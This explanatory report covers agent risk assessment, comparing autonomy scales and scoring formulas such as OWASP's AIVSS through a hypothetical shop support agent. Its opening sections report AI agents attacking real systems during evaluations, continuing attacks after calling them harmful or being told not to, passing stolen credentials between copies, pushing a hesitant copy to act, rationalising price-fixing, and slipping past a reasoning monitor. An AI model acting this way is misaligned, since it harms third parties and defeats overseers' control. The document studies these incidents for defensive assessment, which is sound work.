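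A critic quoted by Fortune objected to saying the Anthropic agents had gone rogue, since they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think the systems they attacked were part of a simulation.

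In September Anthropic revised this verdict and added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It now described the models' reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and their behaviour as reckless. The main evidence came from rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with edited information. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

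Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI found much the same in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). Long-running agents periodically condense their history into a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to suggest that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

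Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. All the attacks were simulated, and Opus 5.5, the one model that didn't attack, may have done better partly because it more often suspected a test.

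The edited summaries show that an explicit prohibition helps a great deal, but a 12% attack rate is far too high for an assessor to treat the prohibition as a boundary. They also show that asking an agent whether an action is allowed doesn't reveal whether it will take that action. Anthropic also found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Its newer live monitors, which block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

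The critic is right that the tests asked for attacks, and Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. Closing the connection would solve the problem if the incidents were only accidents, but if the models also tend to disregard signs of harm, the same thing can happen through any other open route.

### Mapping autonomy levels to risks

A table in *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, is an early attempt to derive risks from autonomy. For each level of autonomy, it describes the AI's role and gives examples of the risks introduced at that level.

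| Level | Role of the AI | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Existing risks |
| 1 | Tool | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2 | Consultant | Too much trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3 | Collaborator | Treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
| 4 | Expert | Widespread ennui; mass loss of jobs; a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
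| 5 | Agent | Misalignment; concentration of power |

These are mostly risks to society, and the table doesn't cover tools. If version 3 of the support agent counts as level 5, the table lists its risks as misalignment and concentration of power, but it doesn't include wrong refunds, which the shop would need to know about. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues expected autonomy to rise as models became more capable, so they had less reason to consider a capable model that a developer deliberately restricts.

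*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) applies the scale to agents and adds threats such as tool misuse and memory poisoning. It calls the highest level a "value-aligned agent", although an agent can be highly autonomous without being aligned.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a stronger claim: the more control people cede to an agent, the more risks arise. They work at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. Their five levels follow how much of a program the model controls:

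1. The model produces output but does not affect what the program does next.
2. It chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
3. It chooses a tool and what to enter into it.
4. It decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. It writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues then consider how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, consistency, privacy and safety. At level 3, for example, an inaccurate model might choose the wrong tool. At level 4, later steps build on the mistake, and at level 5 nothing limits where it leads. An agent that is free to write and run code could also override human control. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

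The OpenAI incident supports the warning about code, since agents used code to gain access that nobody had given them. But the general claim holds only if everything else stays the same. The best reply to it is that autonomy and tool access are distinct, as Feng and colleagues' example of an unsupervised agent with only a calculator shows. Mitchell and colleagues' table puts an agent that writes code in a sealed container at the highest level, but that agent may be less dangerous than one a level down that pays refunds. Versions 2 and 3 of the support agent are both at level 4, because the scale doesn't record who approves an action.

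More human control isn't always safer either, as the comparison of Claude Code's automatic classifier with human testers showed. Mitchell and colleagues could reasonably answer that the classifier is itself a control that people designed and can change, which makes the system semi-autonomous in their terms. But that answer narrows their argument to one against agents that can remove their own limits. They also find that greater autonomy brings benefits as well as risks for some values, such as how much an agent can help a person with a disability.

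### Apollo Research's playbook

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts with where and how people use an agent. It grades loss of control by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". The July incidents would probably count as deviations, because people ended them and the known damage was limited. In persistence, the OpenAI incident comes closest to "bounded". OpenAI staff saw part of the activity in late May and rebuilt the affected server in early July, but by 8 July the agents had restored their way of communicating.

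The playbook separates a model's capabilities and tendencies from three factors outside the model. The deployment context is where and for what purpose an organisation uses the agent. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the agent's surroundings offer, such as internet access. Permissions are what the organisation authorises the agent to do. An organisation can restrict all three now, without waiting for researchers to learn how to measure a model's tendencies.

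For version 3, the deployment context is customer service in one shop, where a serious failure would cost money and expose private data but not endanger lives. The agent's affordances are the mailbox, order database, payment system and memory. Its permissions include refunding up to €200 without asking. If the same agent worked for a hospital pharmacy, its tools and approvals might hardly differ, but a wrong message could injure someone. The tool inventory and autonomy level don't capture that difference, so it is useful to record the deployment context as well.

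The framework depends on the outside limits holding. OpenAI had not granted internet access in the tests that led to the incident, so a list of granted affordances would have made the agent look fairly contained. Anyone assessing a highly capable agent should also ask what it could obtain by misusing each thing it can reach, including services it needs only to install software.

### What EU law takes into account

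The EU AI Act considers both autonomy and tool access, but it applies them to models. Annex XIII, as adopted in 2024, lists seven criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. One criterion covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The others cover the model's size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, and how many businesses and people use it.

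The wording describes autonomy and tool access as if they were properties of the model, but the provider cannot foresee every agent its customers will build.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, treats a model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances separately. Affordances include access to tools and other AI systems, the level of human oversight, and scalability, such as running many copies in parallel. Signatories must assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

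### Many copies and small harms

Scalability is hard to assess by looking at one agent. The OpenAI agents worked on separate tasks, and OpenAI had not enabled communication between them in many of the environments, so an assessor would have answered "no" to OWASP's question about several interacting agents. But the agents left each other notes on the shared server, divided up work and passed on stolen credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this amplified their abilities well beyond what one agent might have achieved. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

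The same thing happened on a smaller scale at AISI, where later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Any place that several copies can write to and read from can connect them, including a log, a shared folder or version 3's long-term memory. The assessor can look for these places in the inventory and then assess the copies together, based on their combined access.

Behaviour that is rare in any one run can also happen often when many copies of an agent are running. Anthropic's July review found six runs with real intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Yet when Anthropic recreated a task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The overall rate was low partly because the models rarely met such conditions. If a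 change at a supplier put thousands of copies in a similar position, many of them could respond in the same way at once.

Actions that are harmless individually can also add up to harm. Suppose competing shops let agents set their prices, and the agents all run on the same model. One agent raising a price by 1% is routine, but if each agent follows the others upwards, customers end up paying much more, and no single log contains an obviously harmful action. This scenario is plausible because, in a business test, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, rationalised taking part in price-fixing, which it had previously described as unethical.

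A shop can limit some of this by capping the shared resource as well as each action. With a daily cap of €2,000 on all refunds combined, ten copies of version 3 could not lose more than that in a day. But the shop cannot detect a pattern across its competitors' agents. That requires someone who can see many deployments, such as the model's provider or a regulator.

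## Scoring one vulnerability with the OWASP formula

After listing an agent's threats, an assessor has to decide which to deal with first. OWASP's scoring system, AIVSS, scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. A vulnerability is a specific flaw, such as an agent's tendency to follow instructions hidden in an email. AIVSS starts from CVSS, the score security teams already use for ordinary software, and raises it according to the agent's autonomy, tools and other properties.

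### The CVSS base score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard from FIRST, an association of security-incident teams. Version 4.0, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has four groups of metrics: Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. The Base group covers the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. The Base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much damage that would do. Vulnerability databases and security scanners widely use CVSS, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026).

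The assessor answers eleven questions to get a base score. Five concern the attack: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether special conditions must hold, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another person has to do something. The other six concern the damage. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists them as the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first for the system with the flaw and then for any other systems. Each loss is rated high, low or none.

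OWASP explains in an earlier version of AIVSS that experts sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups of similar severity and gave each group a score. The calculator looks up the group's score instead of adding up the answers, then subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst case in the group.

A base score measures severity, which is only part of risk. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, notes that the Threat and Environmental metrics supply the missing context, and that only the organisation using the software can fill them in. Many organisations don't fill them in because it takes time and money.

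### Why OWASP adds to it

OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a reporting tool that only displays data, but the same flaw is catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) similarly criticizes CVSS 4.0 for rating only static features, which misses how easily someone can hijack an agent's instructions and how much riskier a skill becomes in combination with others.

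Huang announced version 0.8 of the OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It appears to be the latest version, although the project had planned to release version 1.0 this year (AppSec Adventures, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025).

### The ten factors

The assessor rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the ten factors that OWASP links to its core risks. This table shortens the criteria.

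| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or no outside access | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Text directs searches and answers | Text directs plans and tool calls |
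| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Unpredictability | Same input, same result | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Memory | None | Within a session | Across sessions |
| Changing identity | One fixed account | Limited switches, for example per tool | Takes on new roles while running |
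| Several agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

The autonomy criteria are coarse. An agent that can refund up to €5 without approval and one that can refund up to €5,000 both score 1, because both act alone in a live payment system. Their tool scores might differ, since a tight limit gets 0.5 instead of 1.

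### The formula

The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first step raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. If the CVSS score is 6, the gap is 4, and a factor sum of 5 for the agent adds about half of that, or about 2 points. The second step reduces the total if the organisation has defences in place.

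| Input | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| CVSS base score, version 4.0 | 0 to 10 |
| Factor sum | 0 to 10, in steps of 0.5 |
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw; 0.97 if someone has shown how to; 0.50 if no attack is known |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 for weak or no mitigation; 0.83 for partial; 0.67 for strong |

The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity band using the CVSS boundaries: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

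Both defaults are cautious. OWASP recommends a threat multiplier of 0.97 unless the assessor has reason to choose another, because anyone can copy the text of a prompt injection, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. The default mitigation factor is 1.00 because defences for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass.

In the SQL injection example, a score of 8.0 becomes Critical only if the factor sum is at least 5. A sum of 5 gives 8.97, which rounds to 9.0, while a sum of 4.5 leaves the rating at High.

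### The earlier formula

Before version 0.8, OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applied the threat multiplier. The project weighted the two equally because it considered the flaw and the agent equally important. But a less capable agent could have a factor sum below the CVSS score, and averaging the two then made a serious flaw seem less severe.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) still used the averaging formula to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for agents that make purchases. In one threat, an agent reuses a payment authorisation meant for a single purchase. This threat has a CVSS score of 8.9 and, in the simplest setup, a factor sum of 4.0. The averaging formula lowers the score to 6.3 (Medium), whereas the current formula gives 9.3 (Critical) from the same inputs.

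The current formula removes this problem because only mitigation can bring the final score below the CVSS score. The two versions produce very different numbers, so a reader needs to know which one an assessor used. Natural language also replaced goal-driven planning in the list of factors.

### Two of OWASP's examples

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker types malicious instructions into an internet-facing agent that can use the company's internal code-generation tools, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. The agent gets 1 for every factor except memory and self-modification, which get 0.5 each, so the sum is 9.0. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, and the final score is 9.9.

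In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant over a long series of exchanges, and the assistant then gives inaccurate answers without triggering any alarm. The CVSS score is much lower here, at 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the damage small. The assistant gets 0.5 for autonomy, 0 for tools, changing identity and other agents, and 1 for each of the remaining six factors. The sum is 6.5, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the final score is 7.1, which is High.

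OWASP uses this second example to show that an agent's properties can matter more than the flaw. When the uplift exceeds the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw, for instance by shortening the agent's memory or adding oversight.

That is sensible advice, but the example doesn't follow OWASP's criteria. It gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because the assistant "updates its own goal state" during the conversation. The criteria require a 1 to go to an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. Aviv and colleagues apply the factor only to agents that can alter their own code, prompt, configuration or policy while running. With 0.5 for self-modification, the score falls to 6.7, and with 0 it falls to 6.3, both of which are Medium.

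The CVSS score of 2.1 has the opposite problem. It treats the attack as requiring user interaction because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but the CVSS User Interaction metric covers only participation by people other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise the base score, so the example's final score of 7.1 depends on two questionable ratings, one that raises it and one that lowers it.

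OWASP scores an example for each of its ten core risks. Three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low under CVSS alone, but seven are Critical and three High under AIVSS. The AIVSS scores are high partly because OWASP chose serious cases, but a team whose findings all fall into the top two bands gets little help in deciding which to address first.

### Prompt injection in the support agent

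Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions for the shop's support agent. Assume a CVSS score of 6.0 for all three versions, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. These are reasonable ratings for the ten factors:

| Factor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Natural language | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
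| Unpredictability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Changing identity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | **2.0** | **3.5** | **5.0** |
| **AIVSS** | **6.8** | **7.4** | **7.9** |
| **Band** | **Medium** | **High** | **High** |

For version 3, the uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94, which gives 7.94 before rounding.

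Versions 2 and 3 are in the same band, although only version 2 needs approval. Removing the approvals accounts for just 0.39 of the difference between their scores, and the long-term memory for another 0.19. The formula separates version 1 from version 2 more clearly, because their scores fall on either side of 7.0.

Even that boundary depends on the assessor's judgment. Version 1 gets 0 for tools here because its drafts stay inside the shop, but saving a draft changes something, so a stricter assessor could give it 0.5. The score would then be 6.97, which rounds to 7.0, and version 1 would be High as well. An assessor could also rate natural language higher, because customers' messages influence which orders the agent looks up, and that would have the same effect. Such disagreements may be uncommon, since eight independent raters reproduced Aviv and colleagues' severity bands in 111 of 120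 ratings.

With the same inputs, OWASP's earlier averaging formula would give 3.9, 4.6 and 5.3. Version 1 would be Low and the other two Medium.

### Approvals and serious flaws

Raising any factor by a full point closes 9.7% of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, assuming the default threat multiplier. The effect therefore depends on how large the gap is:

| CVSS score | What a full point for autonomy adds |
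|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.77 |
| 6.0 | 0.39 |
| 9.4 | 0.06 |

In OWASP's tool-misuse example, cutting autonomy from 1 to 0 lowers the unrounded score from 9.92 to 9.87, and both round to 9.9. Requiring an engineer to approve every action before it runs would not change the rounded score, even though approval is most useful when an attack could take over internal systems.

This means the score reflects little about autonomy in the cases where a company most needs to decide how much to allow. One could defend this because the flaw is still there, and still severe, whoever approves the agent's actions. An assessor could try to credit the approvals through the mitigation factor, but that creates other problems.

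For minor flaws, the agent's properties affect the score more than the flaw does. Version 3 would score 4.9 even with a CVSS score of 0, meaning a flaw that does no damage. So no flaw in version 3 can be rated Low without mitigation.

### Equal weights

The formula gives every factor the same weight for every risk and doesn't use OWASP's table of which factors increase which risks. Suppose the shop kept the approvals in version 2 but gave the agent long-term memory and let it work with one other agent. The factor sum would rise by 1, to 4.5, and the score to 7.7. Removing only the approvals would also give 7.7. But the two changes affect refund fraud very differently, because only the second lets the agent pay a stranger without approval.

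Adding up the factors also hides whether an attack is possible, because other properties can make up for a missing precondition. Version 1 has no refund tool but still scores 6.8, mainly because its calculation starts from the same CVSS score as the other versions.

The lowest tool rating covers both agents with read-only tools and agents with no outside access. These agents differ greatly in their exposure to prompt injection, since the attacker's text reaches the support agent through its read-only mail search. The context factor may capture some of this difference, though its criteria don't include whether strangers can write what the agent reads.

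If an assessor rates an agent once and uses the same factor sum for all its flaws, the flaws stay in the order of their CVSS scores, because the formula moves each score the same fraction of the way towards 10. OWASP avoids this by rating the factors separately for each flaw. For a compromised software library, for example, the natural language factor gets 0, since the malicious code runs whatever anyone types. The assessor then has to make ten new ratings for every flaw, and in OWASP's own ten examples the only change to the ranking is that cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places.

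The factors are more useful for comparing different agents. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 would get 7.6 in version 1, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 gets 7.9 in version 3. A company with dozens of agents might reasonably fix the second flaw first, even though its CVSS score is lower.

### Counting the same access twice

CVSS already has metrics for damage to other systems. OWASP tells assessors to base those ratings on everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and contact with other agents. The tools factor and the factor for multiple agents then count much of the same access again. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises the CVSS score and also gives the agent the full point for tools.

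Approvals can enter the calculation twice as well. An attack that succeeds only if an employee approves a refund requires another person's participation, which lowers its CVSS score. Suppose the assessor therefore gives version 2 a base score of 5.0 and leaves version 3 at 6.0. Version 2 now gets 6.7, which is Medium, and version 3 is still High. This matches the difference between them better than the first calculation did, but most of the improvement comes from CVSS. Assessors who use AIVSS should record which facts the base score already counts, because otherwise two assessors could reach different results from the same inventory.

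### What mitigation does to the score

Strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67. The maximum score before this step is 10, so a flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7 and can never be rated High. Partial mitigation limits the score to 8.3, which rules out Critical.

In OWASP's highest-scoring example, an attacker takes over an agent that directs all the others in a company, causing data leaks and deletions. The score is 10.0. With strong mitigation it would be 6.7, slightly below the unmitigated score of 6.8 for version 1 of the support agent, which can only write drafts.

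A defence counts as strong if the organisation has tested it and can enforce it consistently under real conditions. Where applicable, it should also block the action if it fails. The standard for partial mitigation is much lower and includes defences nobody has tested against realistic attacks. An assessor might call the €200 refund limit a partial mitigation, although it has already helped keep the tools rating at 0.5. Version 3's score would then drop from 7.9 to 6.6, below version 1's, even though the limit doesn't stop an attacker from obtaining many smaller refunds.

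The fixed values can also understate the effect of a good defence. If a check in the payment software blocked every false refund, the score would still fall by only a third. A report would be more informative if it gave the score without mitigation and described separately what each defence stops.

### OWASP's replies

OWASP acknowledges several of these limits. It describes the scores as ordinal and advises against averaging them across findings. Assessors should use the severity bands and treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a 9.4 is no less urgent than a 9.7. A difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, is still meaningful.

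Using bands reduces false precision, but the bands come from the same arithmetic. OWASP's rule treats 7.0 and 8.9 as equivalent but puts 6.9 in a lower band. The shop should therefore treat versions 2 and 3 of the support agent as equally urgent, while a half-point disagreement about drafts could move version 1 into a higher band. An assessor can check for this by recalculating the score with each doubtful rating one step higher and one step lower. If the band changes, the report should give both bands.

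The 0.67 mitigation floor reflects OWASP's judgment that no defence can fully remove the risks of an unpredictable agent. OWASP calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. That could improve the value, but any flaw with the strongest mitigation will stay out of the High band as long as that mitigation multiplies the score by less than 0.7.

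The project is also preparing a decision-tree method based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an assessor answers a series of questions to reach a decision instead of a number. OWASP intends it to complement the scores. A tree could handle approvals better than a sum can. The assessor might first check whether an injected instruction can reach a tool that moves money, and then whether a person has to approve the action. Versions 2 and 3 would take different branches at the second question, however the assessor rated their memory or logs.

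### Release gates and rescoring

OWASP recommends using the scores to decide how much review an agent needs before release, and divides the work between two groups. A governance board of senior staff, including the heads of security, legal and privacy, decides which kinds of agents the organisation allows, where they may run and what minimum controls they need. A separate committee of security, privacy and engineering specialists classifies each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before deployment and again when it changes substantially.

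Agents with a higher risk classification undergo deeper testing and may require an attempted attack by the organisation's own testers, extra human approvals, or permission from the board or a small release committee. Lower-risk agents can go through a shorter process.

OWASP doesn't specify which scores lead to which classification, and the committee also uses its own judgment, so it can correct for the formula's weaknesses. For example, the shop could require the committee's permission for any agent that pays out money without approval, whatever its score. If the review process depended only on the severity band, versions 2 and 3 would go through the same review.

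Assessors should also repeat the scoring after important changes. OWASP lists new agents, tools, models, memory stores and outside connections, as well as newly discovered attacks and new regulatory guidance. It also recommends regular reviews, for instance quarterly or yearly, and considering changes in combination as well as individually.

Moving from version 2 to version 3 would trigger a new assessment because it adds a memory store. Turning off approval for small refunds during the Christmas rush might not trigger one, since OWASP's examples don't mention approval settings and an administrator may not consider the change architectural. The shop should add approval changes to the list of triggers. It also has to decide how to classify the agent as a whole, because the formula scores one flaw at a time and OWASP advises against averaging the results.

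## Scoring a whole agent

A vulnerability score helps a security team decide which flaw to fix first. The shop also has to decide whether its support agent should be reviewed before its other agents, and it can't tell that from a list of flaw scores. Aviv and colleagues, for example, gave each of their 48 payment threats an AIVSS score. Eight reached the High band, but those scores don't provide a rating for the payment protocol as a whole.

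*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) scores ten threats to a single network-monitoring agent. Each threat is rated from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, and the three ratings are multiplied. Flooding the agent with work scored the maximum of 27, and no threat scored below 9, a score the paper elsewhere calls high priority. These scores help the agent's owner decide which threats to address first, but a company with twenty agents still wouldn't know which agent to review first.

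A score for a whole agent starts from what the agent can reach and how independently it acts. An assessor can therefore calculate the score before anyone has found a flaw, and fixing a flaw doesn't lower it. Companies can use the score to rank agents for review, decide which actions need approval, and notice when an agent has gained power since its last assessment.

### Multiplying four factors

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) has the simplest formula:

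system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Convenience features | Affects customers or routine decisions, with a fallback | Revenue, safety or legal duties depend on it |
| Autonomy | Recommends, and people review | Acts within limits such as approvals or policy rules | Chains tools, starts jobs or adapts across sessions |
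| Permission | Narrow, read-only, nothing sensitive | Targeted changes, or well-separated sensitive data | Changes live systems or acts as a user |
| Impact | One isolated event, easy to reverse | Between the two | Spreads quickly and is hard to reverse |

The scale is unclear because the text describes five points, but the scoring table has only three (1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high). The paper's high-risk example, an agent that can change access policies in a live system, has ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3. These multiply to 54, but the paper gives a score of 48, which no four ratings from 1 to 3 can produce. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), which announced the method, also gives 48.

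CBRA has Low, Medium and High tiers but no numerical boundaries between them, so the assessor has to compare the agent with written examples. An agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies is Low, a shop's chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules is Medium, and a bank's trading algorithm is High. The tier determines how many of the Alliance's 240-odd AI controls apply, from a core subset at Low to all the relevant ones at High.

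### The Degree of Autonomy score

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine a product with a weighted sum. Their Degree of Autonomy score is meant for banks and other financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst harm an incorrect or manipulated output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). At level 2, actions go ahead after a timeout unless someone intervenes. T adds up the agent's tools using these weights, up to a maximum of 20:

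| Type of tool | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Internal dashboard |
| Reads from an outside service | 1.0 | Market data feed |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Drafting a document |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Wire transfer |

The highest possible score is 38. The top tier starts at 28.5 (75% of the maximum) and the middle tier at 15.2 (40%). Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate the score with 17 simulated agents. One executes trades and has I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13, so its score is 30 + 5.2 = 35.2.

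The limit on T keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One simulated agent indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. A plain sum of I × A and the tool weights would give it 32, above three of the six middle-tier agents. The actual formula gives it 9.2, well inside the lowest tier. One drawback of the limit is that 40 tools that read internal data count as much as four that can send money irreversibly, because both reach 20.

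In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring, tools add at most 8 points, which isn't enough to reach the middle tier from zero but can still push an agent over a boundary. In their own table, five of the six middle-tier agents would be in the lowest tier without their tools, and two of the four top-tier agents would drop to the middle. Their result is therefore narrower than their claim to have proved that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier.

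A more serious problem is that an agent whose every action needs approval always lands in the lowest tier. With A = 1, even the greatest possible impact and the most dangerous tools give only 6 + 8 = 14. For the lowest tier, the framework requires only a pre-release check on the distribution of outputs. Top-tier agents also need prompt injection tests and tests with extreme values for every tool input. An agent that makes wire transfers would not need those tests if an employee clicks "approve" each time, whether or not the employee reads the request. An assessor should set A to 1 only after testing the approvals.

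### Averaging twelve dimensions

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates twelve dimensions from 1 to 3 and averages those that apply to the agent. They include autonomy, access to systems and data, memory, and whether people can undo the agent's actions. Its tier rules are:

- **Low:** every dimension is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest dimension is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
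- **High:** any dimension is 3, or the agent is at level L5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale.

Under these rules, the average never changes an agent's rating, although TrustX describes it as the way to tell Low from Medium. A single 3 makes the agent High, and otherwise a single 2 makes it Medium. An agent is Low only if every dimension is 1, so its average is always 1.

The paper's decision-support agent shows why the rule about a single 3 exists. It averages only 1.42, but it is rated High because it handles regulated data such as medical records. TrustX addresses the objection that the rule is too strict and could discourage useful tools, such as the ambient voice technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. It argues that flagging a serious risk early gives developers time to build safeguards.

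The rule makes the tiers less useful for ranking agents. Of the seven typical agents in the paper, four are High, three are Medium and none is Low. Even a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is Medium, because it has session memory and access to internal code. A company could use the average to rank agents within a tier.

The ratings also need checking against the written criteria. An agent with "full transaction execution authority" should score 3 for action authority, but the paper's own example of a transaction agent scores only 1. A score of 3 would move that agent from Medium to High.

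### Scoring one action at a time

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, also use an average, but they score each action separately. A language model or a person rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy and consent, in each context that matters. The formula first averages the contexts within each dimension, then combines the dimensions:

score = 100 × sum of (dimension weight × dimension rating) ÷ sum of dimension weights

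With the sample thresholds, the agent may act without asking if the action scores below 30. From 30 to 60 it needs safeguards suited to the risk, and above 60 it has to pass the decision to a person.

In the paper's example, a web agent is about to submit someone's personal details to create an account. Consent scores 0.80 and autonomy 0.72, but the overall score is 58, just below the threshold for passing the decision to a person. The agent instead asks the user to confirm the email address and verify their identity.

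AURA also calculates the variance of the ratings, to show whether a few of them account for most of the risk. Here the variance is 0.07, or about 53 on the paper's concentration scale of 0 to 100. When the value is high, the assessor should look at the individual ratings even if the average is low.

Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to general dimensions, 40% to industry-specific ones and 10% to action-specific ones. If an action is harmless except for one extreme danger specific to it, that danger adds at most 10 points to the score, and the agent may go ahead without asking.

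To get a single figure for a whole agent, an assessor could take its highest-scoring action, as with autonomy levels.

### Scoring the support agent

For CBRA, suppose the assessor uses the three-point scale and gives the support agent these ratings:

| Factor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Permission | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
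| **Product** | **4** | **16** | **36** |

Permission stays at 2 because version 1 already reads private orders, and the other versions can make only limited payments. Impact rises in version 3 because the agent could write to every customer overnight, and a false note in its memory could affect later sessions.

The ratings for TrustX assume that the approvals in version 2 work, that customers' details are confidential but not "regulated", and that the shop's mail and payment accounts count as internal systems.

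| Dimension | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effects that build up over time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| System reach | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of people affected | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Memory | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of undoing actions | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
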